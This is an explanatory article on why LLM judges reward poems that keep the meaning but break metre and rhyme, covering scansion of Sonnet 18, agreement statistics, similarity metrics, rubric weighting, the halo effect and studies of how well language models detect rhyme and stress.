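# Why LLM judges credit poems that match in meaning but fail in form, and how human raters differ

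## What does it mean for a poem to match in meaning and fail in form?

An LLM judge is a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, prompted to score or compare texts written by people or other models. Researchers use LLM judges for work they once hired human raters to do, because a model can grade thousands of texts at little cost and write out a reason for each mark. Most of the texts these judges grade are prose. Poems are harder to grade because a poem can convey the right meaning but break the pattern it is meant to follow. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma, Yao and Haensch, 2025), two scholars from the project marked Chinese poems by the model Gemma 2. The poems averaged 4.56 out of 5 for theme but only 1.72 for prosody (rhyme, tone and rhythm), a weakness that the study's LLM judges largely missed.

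### Form, metre and register

Form is how a poem is built, as distinct from what it is about, a definition that *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (Walsh, Preus and Antoniak, 2024) takes from the reference literature on poetics. In grading, it means the patterns a reader can count or hear: metre, rhyme, line and stanza structure, tonal pattern and required repetition. Metre is the rule that fixes the pattern of syllables in a line, and scansion means marking the syllables to show which pattern a line follows. Register, which is separate from form, is the level and kind of language a text uses, such as formal, archaic or colloquial. A poem can keep its metre perfectly and still use the wrong register.

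Some forms have strict rules. A sonnet has fourteen lines, usually with a set metre and rhyme scheme. Blank verse has a metre but no rhyme, and free verse has no consistent metre. A poem can therefore fail in form only if its task, title or tradition sets a form for it to follow. Poets also stretch and break the rules on purpose, as Walsh and colleagues point out, so a departure from the pattern is not necessarily a fault.

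### Two lines of Sonnet 18

Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 begins, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", and its second line is "Thou art more lovely and more temperate". Both lines are in iambic pentameter, which has ten syllables in five pairs, each a weak position followed by a strong one. A plain modern paraphrase might be, "Should I say you're like a day in the summer? You're more attractive, and you're not so extreme."

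The table compares all four lines with the template, where W marks a weak position and S a strong one. Capitals mark the syllables that are clearly stressed in ordinary speech. For Shakespeare's first line, the capitals follow *Maxent Metrics* (2009), the linguist Bruce Hayes's lecture notes on English verse.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
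| Template | W | S | W | S | W | S | W | S | W | S | |
| Sonnet, line 1 | Shall | I | com- | PARE | thee | to | a | SUM- | mer's | DAY | |
| Sonnet, line 2 | Thou | art | more | LOVE- | ly | and | more | TEM- | per- | ate | |
| Paraphrase, line 1 | Should | I | SAY | you're | like | a | DAY | in | the | SUM- | mer |
| Paraphrase, line 2 | You're | more | at- | TRAC- | tive | and | you're | NOT | so | ex- | TREME |

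In Shakespeare's lines, every clearly stressed syllable sits in a strong position, but some strong positions hold syllables with little stress, such as "I" and "to" in the first line and "art" and "and" in the second. *Deep-speare* (2018), which describes a sonnet-writing program, marks the first line as five regular unstressed–stressed pairs, but that is the metrical template rather than the way anyone would say the line. Such mismatches are normal. In *Basics of Iambic Pentameter* (2015), Hayes and Schuh report that only 12% of lines in a corpus of Shakespeare and Milton match the template perfectly.

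The paraphrase fails differently. Both of its lines have eleven syllables. Poets often add an unstressed syllable at the end of a line, as Shakespeare does in all fourteen lines of Sonnet 20, so the "-mer" of "summer" could be acceptable, but the stressed "-treme" could not. In the first paraphrased line, "say" and "day" also land in weak positions, each followed by an unstressed syllable in a strong position. Poets reverse such pairs mostly at the start of a line or after a pause, and there is no pause here.

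Lines can fail in form to different degrees. In *Maxent Grammars for the Metrics of Shakespeare and Milton*, Hayes, Wilson and Shisko (2012) list metrical constraints, such as one against stress in a weak position, and give each a weight fitted to the poets' actual lines. The penalty of a line L is Σ λᵢχᵢ(L), where λᵢ is the weight of constraint i and χᵢ(L) is the number of times the line violates it. The higher the penalty, the less probable the line. Milton's "And short retirement urges sweet return" reads easily as pentameter. "Ode to the West Wind by Percy Bysshe Shelley", which two earlier metrists offered as a test line, has an acceptable length but does not sound like pentameter at all.

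Even counting syllables involves decisions. Many people today pronounce "temperate" as "temp-rate", which leaves the second line one syllable short. *Analysis of Sonnet 18* (2011), an automatic scan on a poetry website, gives the line nine syllables and doesn't mark "temperate" as rhyming with "date" in line four. The two words rhyme only if the reader gives "temperate" three syllables and pronounces the last one in full.

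With that caution, a program or a patient reader can count much of what the paraphrase loses: the ten syllables, the placing of the stresses, and the rhymes. The paraphrase has "summer" and "extreme" at its line-endings, so the later endings "May" and "date" have nothing to rhyme with. Sound patterns can also be counted to some extent, though it is harder to tell whether anyone hears the difference. Five of Shakespeare's words contain an *m*, two of them the repeated "more", compared with three in the paraphrase.

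Register and freshness need judgement. A word list can show that "thee" and "thou" are gone, but a reader has to judge that "attractive" sounds more like a dating profile than a love sonnet. Whether the comparison with summer seems fresh or worn depends on what else that reader has read.

The paraphrase also loses a little of the sense. In Shakespeare's time, "temperate" applied to both weather and character, and "not so extreme" covers the two only roughly. Koziev and Sinev (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Automatic Poetry Generation and Evaluation*, adopt a definition of poetry in which rhythm, rhyme and line structure help construct the meaning. If that is right, no paraphrase fully matches a poem in meaning. Here, "matching in meaning" refers only to matching the content that a prose summary would also carry.

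### What counts as metre in other languages

English metre is based on stress, and classical Chinese metre on tone. Each Chinese character is one syllable, and the rules for regulated verse of the Tang dynasty (618–907) set the number of characters in a line at five or seven and specify where level tones and the other, "oblique" tones may go. Many Sanskrit metres, and those of classical Arabic, are based on syllable length. A syllable is short if it ends in a short vowel and long if it has a long vowel or a closing consonant, and the metre prescribes the order of longs and shorts.

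A rater who knows only English verse would therefore listen for the wrong thing in all three. Evidence about an LLM judge in one tradition also may not apply to another. A judge that follows English stress well may be useless on Chinese tones, and failing on Tang poems does not show that it would fail on sonnets.

### What an LLM judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt usually contains the writer's task, the text to be graded, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria and score levels. Some prompts also include a reference, which is a model answer or source text for the judge to compare with the graded text. In a prompt for grading poems, Ma and colleagues told the model to act as an expert in classical Chinese literature, gave it the poem, the requested theme and form, and five criteria, and asked for a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

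An LLM judge returns a score, often with a paragraph of reasons. Some methods calculate the score from the model's probabilities instead of using the number it writes. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) averages the answers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and rounds the result. If the model assigns 60% to 4 and 40% to 5, the average is 4.4 and the score is 4.

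*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes pointwise scoring, where the judge gives a single text an absolute mark, from pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two. A judge that sees only the paraphrase of Sonnet 18 has to supply its own standard for a seven out of ten. If it also sees the original, it only has to prefer one, and the contrast may draw its attention to the metre. Some of the evidence on which method works better comes from other fields. *SoK* (2026), a review of how legal answers are graded, reports that GPT-5.4 matched attorneys' rankings more closely when it compared pairs than when it applied a rubric, but also that pairwise judges favour texts because of their position in the prompt or their length. A comparison also doesn't show how good either poem is, since the better one may still be bad.

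### Generous judges and judges with the wrong order

Two numbers describe how a judge's marks compare with experts' marks. The mean difference is the judge's average mark minus the experts' average for the same texts on the same scale. If it is positive, the judge is inflating scores relative to those experts. Rank correlation, or Spearman's rho, measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the texts, regardless of how high or low their marks are. It ranges from −1 to 1. If no marks tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts.

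Here is an invented judge marking five poems out of ten:

| Poem | Experts | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| B | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| C | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| D | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| E | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Mean | 4.8 | 7.0 | +2.2 |

The judge is more than two points too generous, yet it puts the poems in exactly the experts' order, so every d is zero and rho is 1. A second judge gives the same five poems these marks, with ranks in brackets:

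| Poem | Experts | Judge | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (5th) | 8 (1st) | 4 | 16 |
| B | 3 (4th) | 5 (3rd) | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 (3rd) | 6 (2nd) | 1 | 1 |
| D | 6 (2nd) | 2 (5th) | −3 | 9 |
| E | 8 (1st) | 3 (4th) | −3 | 9 |
| Mean | 4.8 | 4.8 | | Sum: 36 |

The mean difference is zero, and rho is 1 − (6 × 36)/(5 × 24) = −0.8. This judge gives its highest score to the poem that the experts ranked last, yet it would look accurate to anyone who compared only the averages. The generous judge would be safe to use for picking the best of the five poems, but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough to print.

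Neither number measures attention to form directly. If all five poems have broken metre, a judge that ignores metre can still order them well by their imagery, and its fault will appear only as inflation. If some poems scan and others do not, the same judge will make mistakes in the order. Five poems are also far too few for a real test, since a random ordering would be perfect about once in 120 tries.

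### Not detecting, not weighting, not being asked

Suppose an LLM judge gives the paraphrase nine out of ten as the opening of a sonnet, and a poet gives it three. People often confuse several explanations for such a gap. The judge may be unable to detect the fault in form, it may detect the fault but give it little weight, or the prompt may not have asked about form.

The last is the easiest to check, because it is in the prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) prints a general-purpose prompt whose criteria are helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The paraphrase is clear and reasonably accurate, and metre would count towards completeness only if the user's request had mentioned it. Human raters get rubrics like this too. Koziev and Sinev describe a study of generated poems in which raters scored fluency, coherence, meaningfulness and "poeticness",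 and metre could count only under the last. A missing criterion does not explain the scores given by Ma and colleagues' judges, since their prompt named tonal pattern and rhyme.

A judge that gives a fault too little weight may reveal this in its written reasons. It might, for example, write that a poem's "metre is irregular" and still give it a nine. The clearest cases come from school mathematics. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro grade students' exam answers. The model labelled a wrong substitution in one answer a "Major Error" but awarded 11 points out of 14, where the expert had awarded 2. In another answer, it identified both of the student's mistakes but gave 10 points where the expert gave 5. Mao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the two examples don't show how common the pattern is. But of the 64 answers on which Gemini's mark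 differed from the expert's by at least two points, they attributed 26 to disagreement over how severely to punish an error.

When a judge doesn't mention a fault, it is harder to tell whether the judge detected it. Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score news summaries, and trained simple classifiers called probes to predict expert ratings from the models' internal activations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On fluency, the models' reported scores agreed with the experts less than chance would predict, with an alpha of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. The probes reached 0.56 and 0.60, so the models held information that tracked the experts' ratings but was not reflected in their scores. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which were trained on expert ratings that the judges never saw. The rubric may also have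 misled the judges, because it asked for text without formatting problems and every summary was in lower case. Still, an inaccurate score is weak evidence that a model failed to detect a fault.

One could test the paraphrase by asking the judge to mark the stressed syllables and then score the lines again with metre in the rubric. Wrong stresses would suggest that the judge failed to detect the metrical faults. Correct stresses and a score still at nine would suggest that it detected the faults but gave them little weight. A lower score would suggest that the first prompt was at fault for omitting metre. The test needs a sonnet that scans as a control, because some judges may lower every poem's score when the rubric mentions metre. An obscure sonnet would work better than Sonnet 18, which any current model will recognise.

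## How does a grading procedure come to reward meaning more than form?

Even a judge that can scan any line perfectly might give high marks to a poem with broken metre. The cause could be what the judge compares the poem with, what it is prompted to assess, or how its marks are added up.

### Similarity metrics

Researchers have long used automatic metrics to grade translations and other machine-written text against a reference. One of the simplest is embedding cosine. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score for vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and 24/25, or 0.96, for the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3).

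BERTScore works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder gives each token a vector that depends partly on the words around it. For every token in the graded text, the metric finds the reference token with the highest cosine similarity, and the average of these similarities is the precision, P. Matching from the reference to the graded text gives the recall, R. The final score is 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the reference is "more lovely" and the graded text is "more attractive". If the two "more"s have a similarity of 0.95, "lovely" and "attractive" have 0.80, and the other pairs are lower, then P, R and the final score are all 0.875. The calculation doesn't include syllable counts, so it doesn't penalize the extra syllable in "attractive".

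COMET, a metric for translation quality, uses an encoder to turn the source text, the translation and a reference translation into vectors. A second network, trained on human ratings of translations, converts these vectors into a score. COMET could learn to give higher scores for metre if the raters had done so, but people rating ordinary prose have no reason to.

Rearranging the first line of Sonnet 18 to "To a summer's day shall I compare thee" keeps all eight words, ten syllables and the meaning, but puts the stressed syllables "sum-", "day" and "-pare" in weak positions. Embedding cosine and BERTScore should both stay high despite the broken meter, since the words are the same and appear in similar contexts.

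Some metrics count shared words instead of comparing vectors. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) used a reward of this kind to train a small model to write poems. The reward gives 60% of the weight to the words a poem shares with a reference poem, and 40% to the longest run of shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed. With Shakespeare's line as the reference, the rearranged line would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The sonnet's second line, which scans, would score zero because it shares no words with the first.

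Results from real poems also show that BERTScore does not measure rhyme, although the two sometimes move in the same direction. *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026) reports BERTScore and rhyme for four models before and after training on Arabic verse. ALLaM's rhyme adherence rose from 14.4% to 55.4%, while its BERTScore went from 80.6 to 80.9. Qwen3's rhyme adherence rose from 11.3% to 50.9%, while its BERTScore fell by about a point. BERTScore rose by 4 and 7 points for the other two models.

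Similarity metrics can miss serious errors of meaning too. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had three LLMs translate 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Specialists scored each translation out of 100, subtracting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, per hundred words. ChatGPT's version of one passage, from a book of drug recipes full of rare names for minerals and plants, had 13 critical errors and scored 0. Its score on the similarity metric COMET was 73.3%, not far below the 80.1% average for a book that the models translated well. Across the two worst passages, the specialists' scores were 56.7 points lower than for the rest of the recipe book, but the COMET scores were only 4.8 points lower.

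The specialists marked terminology and accuracy but not style, so the study does not test form. Its result for the well-translated book is more relevant to poetry. The specialists' scores for that book averaged 95.2 and varied little, and none of the study's seven metrics correlated significantly with them. A faithful paraphrase of a sonnet is similar, because its content is mostly right and its remaining faults are ones the metric was not built to measure.

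Unlike an embedding metric, an LLM judge responds to a prompt, which can mention metre. Zainaldin and colleagues did not test LLM judges, so we cannot simply assume that they share COMET's failure.

### Reference answers

Many judge prompts include a reference and ask whether the graded answer agrees with it, which suits exams. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that with a rubric, small, cheap judges gave exam answers the same scores as expensive ones, and that the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores can shift when the reference answer changes, so judges evidently rely on the reference they are given.

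For a poem, though, "Does this agree with the reference?" is a question about meaning. The rearranged line agrees with Shakespeare's in meaning, so even a judge that recognises metre perfectly should answer yes. The same reference would help in judging form if the prompt asked whether both lines follow the same metre.

Some tests of judges also favour meaning over form. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewords an answer and checks that its score stays the same, on the principle that a robust judge should treat a paraphrase like the original. This is sensible for factual answers, but for sonnets it would favour judges that ignore metre.

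Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a standard that adapts better to poetry. Under it, a judge should change its verdict when an edit alters the quality being graded, and otherwise keep it. They count register among the surface properties that should not affect a verdict. That is reasonable for many tasks, but a sonnet's register and metre are part of what makes it good.

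### What published poetry prompts ask

Published prompts for judging poems differ in how much they include about metre. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) prints one for grading lines of verse written to instructions. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) used Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o to score whole collections of poems, one criterion at a time. *Shaer* (2026) used three judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on Arabic poems. The table compares their criteria with those in three other studies.

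| Study | What the judge scores | Where metre comes in |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* | Following the instruction, required words or endings, sense, grammar | Not mentioned |
| *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* | Creativity, quality and innovativeness, among others | Not mentioned in the prompts for these three |
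| *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* | Compliance, fluency, coherence, poetic quality | No criterion of its own, but the judge receives details such as the required metre for some tasks |
| *Shaer* | Match to the description, meaning, fluency, coherence, poeticness | Left to a separate automatic classifier |
| Ma and colleagues | Prosody, theme, emotion, imagery, language | Part of one criterion out of five |
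| Hernandez and colleagues | Seven aspects of a poem's craft and effect | Named in one, on sound and rhythm; another covers form and line breaks |

Leaving metre out is sometimes reasonable. The first prompt in the table is for tasks such as writing a line that ends with a given word, where there may be no set metre to check. *Shaer* measures metre by other means and reports the result separately. A judge asked only about "quality" might still consider metre, but the score would not show whether it did.

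Mentioning metre may not be enough either. The prompt that Hernandez and colleagues print has a place for the poem but not for the instruction that produced it, so the judge has to infer from the text whether the poem was supposed to be a sonnet. If the metre is bad enough, the poem may look like competent free verse. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the judge the name of the form, though the judge still has to know its tonal rules.

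### How averaging dilutes a metrical failure

Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, each marked from 1 to 5. A poem gets 5, 5, 4 and 4 on the four criteria for content and language, but 1 for prosody because its metre breaks down. Its average is still 19/5 = 3.8, which looks respectable. If the judge misses the fault and gives prosody a 4, the average rises to 4.4.

Noticing the failure therefore lowers the average by only 0.6. Even dropping the prosody mark from 5 to 1 lowers it by only 0.8. With k equally weighted criteria on a scale from 1 to m, a total failure on one criterion lowers the average by at most (m − 1)/k. A poem that scans perfectly but has weaker content, with marks of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, also averages 3.8. The two poems get the same score under this rubric, even if the request was for a strict regulated poem and only one of them qualifies.

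The more criteria a score averages, the less a failure of form lowers it. Hernandez and colleagues combine seven marks, each out of ten, into a score out of 100. If that is a plain average, dropping the sound and rhythm mark from 10 to 1 lowers the score by about 13 or 14 points, depending on how they rescale it. *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* averages four marks, each out of five. Broken metre could lower that average by a whole point, but only if the judge gave the lowest possible mark for compliance because of it. It might also lower the mark for poetic quality.

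Human graders' totals also hide differences between criteria. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature marked 30 essays on a 100-point rubric. The LLM essays had a higher pooled total than the student essays, but this reflected what the rubric rewarded and did not mean they were better written in every respect. The study recommends reporting which criteria produce the total.

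Asking the judge for a single overall mark doesn't avoid the problem, because the model then applies its own weights. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of LLM judges, describes evidence that they weight some criteria more heavily than others without being instructed to. Equal weights are at least visible, but whether a fifth of the total is enough for metre depends on the task. Where the form is essential, a grader could make it a condition of passing instead.

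### The halo effect

A reader who loves a poem's images may also give its metre a higher mark. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the marks for separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the idea in human rating to a 1920 study by Thorndike. Even a judge that could scan a line if asked might give a poem 3 or 4 for prosody instead of 1 because of this effect.

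Early tests found something similar in LLMs. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score summaries on four qualities, including fluency and relevance. Most of its scores correlated with one another much more strongly than human experts' scores did. They then damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that even GPT-4 confused the criteria. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when a model wrote several scores in one reply, earlier scores influenced later ones.

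Marks for different competencies can correlate without a halo effect, since good writers tend to do many things well. To account for this, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimated the mark each essay should get, given its overall quality and the judge's severity, and then correlated the differences between the actual and estimated marks. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, marked 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. The differences had an average correlation of 0.26, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the cheaper models marked each competency in a separate call, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. About half of the effect in those models therefore seems to come from asking for all the marks at once.

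Trained human raters may be no better than LLM judges at resisting the halo effect. On one set of English school essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On a second set, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved because the figures depend heavily on how the analysis is calibrated. If the figures are roughly right, a halo would explain why LLM judges penalise broken metre less than experts do only if poetry experts resist the halo better than essay raters do.

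A halo also differs from generosity. It pulls a writer's marks for different qualities closer together, so it would raise the metre mark of a moving poem and lower that of a dull poem that scans. Generosity would raise both, but eleven of the twelve models marked the Portuguese essays lower, on average, than the human graders had.

None of these tests used poems. The prompt from Ma and colleagues asks for all five marks in one reply, an arrangement that produced more halo in the essay study, but it puts prosody first. If the model followed that order, no earlier mark could have raised the prosody mark, although a good overall impression of the poem still could have.

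### Does an LLM judge behave like a similarity metric?

One hypothesis is that an LLM judge rewards closeness of meaning in the way BERTScore does. Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this, in which the judge measures only meaning. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier research has thoroughly established that judges also change their verdicts in response to length, formatting and register. But a judge that responds to length or formatting may still not respond to metre.

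A judge could agree with human raters fairly often for reasons unrelated to meaning or metre. Chen and colleagues found that simple programs using only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known test of chatbots. Hernandez and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 as a judge, and its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with one human rater's on 30 poems. That is encouraging for its overall scores, but it doesn't show that its marks for rhythm were right.

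The Arabic poems allow a more direct comparison, because Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same models that *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* measured with BERTScore. After training, ALLaM's average score from Gemini rose from 1.97 to 2.56 out of 5 while its BERTScore barely changed, so Gemini's scores clearly reflected something BERTScore does not measure. Qwen3's average from Gemini fell from 1.96 to 1.80, in line with a small drop in BERTScore, even though its rhyme adherence more than quadrupled. But when two annotators with experience in Arabic poetry rated outputs for a sample of 100 prompts, Qwen3's average rose from 2.24 before training to 3.66 after.

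The Qwen3 result could mean that Gemini ignores form, but it could also reflect the test prompts. Fewer than one in seven specified a rhyme, so Gemini usually had no instruction to reward it. Gemini was also harsher than the annotators overall, which is hard to explain if it gives easy credit for the right meaning. To test these explanations, a researcher would have to change a poem's metre and its meaning independently and see which change affects the judge's score.

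## Can language models detect metre and rhyme?

An LLM judge can lower a poem's mark for broken metre only if it can tell that the metre is broken. People do this largely by ear, but a model that reads only text has to infer pronunciation from spelling, which leaves out much of that information.

### Why sound is hard to recover from text

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses them by how often sequences of letters occur together, not by pronunciation. The model receives a number for each token instead of its letters. It can learn that certain numbers tend to go with certain sounds, but it can't sound out a word from its letters.

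Tokens also often cut across syllables. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) give the example of "musical", whose syllables are mu-si-cal but which a tokenizer might split into "mus" and "ical". They measure the mismatch as the share of gaps between letters where the two divisions disagree. "Musical" has six gaps. The syllables divide at the second and fourth and the tokens at the third, so the divisions disagree at three of the six gaps, a distance of 0.5.

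Even a model that saw every letter would have trouble detecting rhyme and metre, because English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation. "Cough" and "tough" end in the same letters but don't rhyme, and "night" rhymes with "kite" despite the different spelling. Spelling also doesn't show stress. The noun "record" is stressed on the first syllable and the verb on the second, and only the sentence shows which one the poet meant.

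Other writing systems leave out different information about sound. *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry* (Tiryaki, 2026) covers verse whose metre depends partly on long vowels. The poets' Arabic script records those vowels, but modern Turkish spelling mostly does not, so a long "bi" looks the same as a short one. Modern Greek marks stress with an accent but has six spellings for the vowel sound "ee".

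### What small models know about pronunciation

Liao and Shi looked for phonetic knowledge with probes, the simple classifiers that Haldar and colleagues used on news summaries. They gave a model a word or a pair of words, recorded its activations at six depths from the first layer to the last, and trained a probe on each set to predict a fact about the sound. As a control, they trained the same probes on random numbers. The table gives the best results for Llama 3.1 8B. R² is the share of the variation the probe accounts for.

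| Task | Material | Best layer | Last layer | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two words rhyme? | 400 pairs | 79.8% right | 74.9% right | About 50% right |
| Which sounds make up the word? | 2,000 words | R² 0.39 | R² 0.19 | R² below 0 |
| How many syllables does it have? | 2,000 words | R² 0.71 | R² 0.62 | R² about 0 or below |

The rhyming pairs never shared their last three letters, so the probe could not succeed by matching endings. The model therefore encoded some information about sound, though it was far from complete. This information was usually clearest between a fifth and three-fifths of the way through the layers and weaker at the end, where the model produces its answer. A model may therefore encode more information about a rhyme than appears in its answers.

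Liao and Shi then tested whether tokenization was part of the problem. Writing "boy" as "b/o/y" forces the tokenizer to keep the letters apart, and this raised the best rhyme result for Llama 3.1 from 79.8% to 85.1%. ByT5-small, which reads text in units no larger than a letter, reached 80.1% with less than a twentieth of Llama's parameters. But when they asked models directly whether words rhymed, the slashes did not reliably help.

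They also compared 1,000 words whose tokens matched their syllables with 1,000 whose tokens did not. For Llama 3.1, the syllable probe reached an R² of 0.94 on the first group and 0.79 on the second. Part of that gap comes from the design, because a probe can succeed by counting tokens when a word has one token per syllable. Counting tokens helps less in predicting a word's sounds, and there the best scores were 0.39 for the first group and 0.35 for the second.

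Their remedy is extra training with the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has a symbol for each speech sound. They trained Llama 3.1 on 4,200 examples. Most were ordinary conversations in which the answer began with phonetic transcriptions of a few words from the question, and the rest were exercises on rhyme, syllables and pronunciation. The model improved on all three tasks, but its scores on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test each fell by about one percentage point. A tokenizer that split words at syllable boundaries would be more direct, but replacing an existing model's tokenizer is a much bigger change.

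McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, found more optimistic results in a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. Their probe identified the sounds of about 96% of words that form a single token, against 42% with random vectors. They then changed the model's internal vector for the word "leet", subtracting the direction for its "ee" vowel and adding the one for the vowel in "bed". As they strengthened the change, the model's rhymes shifted to words with the new vowel. They also found one attention head (a component that copies information between positions in a text) that carries the target word's sound to the place where the model writes its rhyme.

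So even a small model holds phonetic information and uses it to make rhymes. But words that form a single token avoid the splitting problem, and suggesting one rhyme for a given word is a different task from checking a whole poem. Neither study tested stress, which English metre depends on.

### Finding the rhymes in a poem

Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, gave whole poems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 and asked them to list the line-end words that rhymed. They used 100 poems in each of seven languages, and two experts marked the rhymes in every poem. For comparison, they ran RhymeTagger, a fairly simple program that finds words that end nearby lines more often than chance would predict. On the assumption that most of these pairs rhyme, it learns from them which sounds rhyme.

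The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as BERTScore does. Precision is the share of the pairs the model or program marked that an expert also marked, and recall is the share of the expert's pairs that the model or program found. The LLM and RhymeTagger columns both use the expert whose markings give the higher score.

| Language | Expert against expert | Best of the three LLMs | RhymeTagger |
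|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| German | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| English | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| French | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Russian | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Slovene | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Only Claude, and only on French, agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other. The experts disagreed about imperfect rhymes, such as "memory" and "amity", and about how many lines could separate two rhyming words.

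The LLMs often missed rhymes that are spelled differently, such as "praise" and "days". They also grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" as rhymes, apparently because all four end in *e*. Less often, a model imposed a familiar rhyme scheme on a poem that had a different one. For example, one treated a ballad, in which only every second line rhymes, as a series of couplets, and so paired "freak" with "poem".

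Plecháč and colleagues suggest that the models lack any phonetic representation. McLaughlin and colleagues found one in a much smaller model, so this is unlikely to be a general explanation. More plausibly, the LLMs had some phonetic information but relied on spelling when they had to compare dozens of line endings at once. RhymeTagger had an advantage because it works from phonetic transcriptions, while the LLMs had to infer the sounds. The LLMs also saw only one worked example, a limerick.

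Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, asked eight models to classify Greek rhymes by whether the stress falls on the last, second-last or third-last syllable. Claude 4.5 was the most accurate, at 53.8%. Greek spelling usually marks the stress, so much of this task is finding the accent and counting syllables from the end of the word. Rhymes stressed on the third-last syllable were the hardest, and no model classified more than 22% of them correctly.

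Telling a model to reason step by step sometimes made a large difference. GPT-4o rose from 7.7% to 50.0%. Claude 4.5 rose from 26.9% to 53.8%, but only when the prompt also contained examples retrieved from a collection of rhymes. Without those examples, its score fell from 53.8% to 46.2% when it was told to reason. The samples are small, since the percentages fit 26 rhymes per setting, and 53.8% would be 14 correct answers. However, the paper describes a test set of 40 poems.

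The lowest scores probably don't measure phonetic knowledge. Guessing among the three rhyme types would score about a third, far above 7.7%. The published outputs include answers such as "MISS", "STRESS" and "IN", none of which is a type of rhyme. Many failures therefore seem to be answers the scoring program could not read, and part of GPT-4o's gain may have come from giving usable labels.

### Knowing a pronunciation and using it

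Chinese makes it easier to separate knowledge of sounds from knowledge of spelling, because characters don't spell out their pronunciation letter by letter. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) first asked models to write the pronunciation of 5,345 characters in pinyin, the standard romanisation. The models generally did better than people.

They then took well-known four-character idioms and replaced the characters with others that sound the same, producing nonsense that a reader can decode by saying it aloud. Three native speakers decoded nearly all of their samples, but GPT-4o recovered only 61.8% of the idioms. It converted the nonsense into pinyin 99.6% of the time and recovered the idiom from pinyin 94.6% of the time, so doing the two steps in turn should succeed on about 94% of the idioms (0.996 × 0.946). GPT-4o could do both steps but often failed to combine them unless the researchers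 separated them.

The rhyme task showed a similar gap. Given a line from a song, a model had to write a sentence that rhymed with it on the last one or two syllables.

| Model | Last syllable | Last two syllables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 84.8% |

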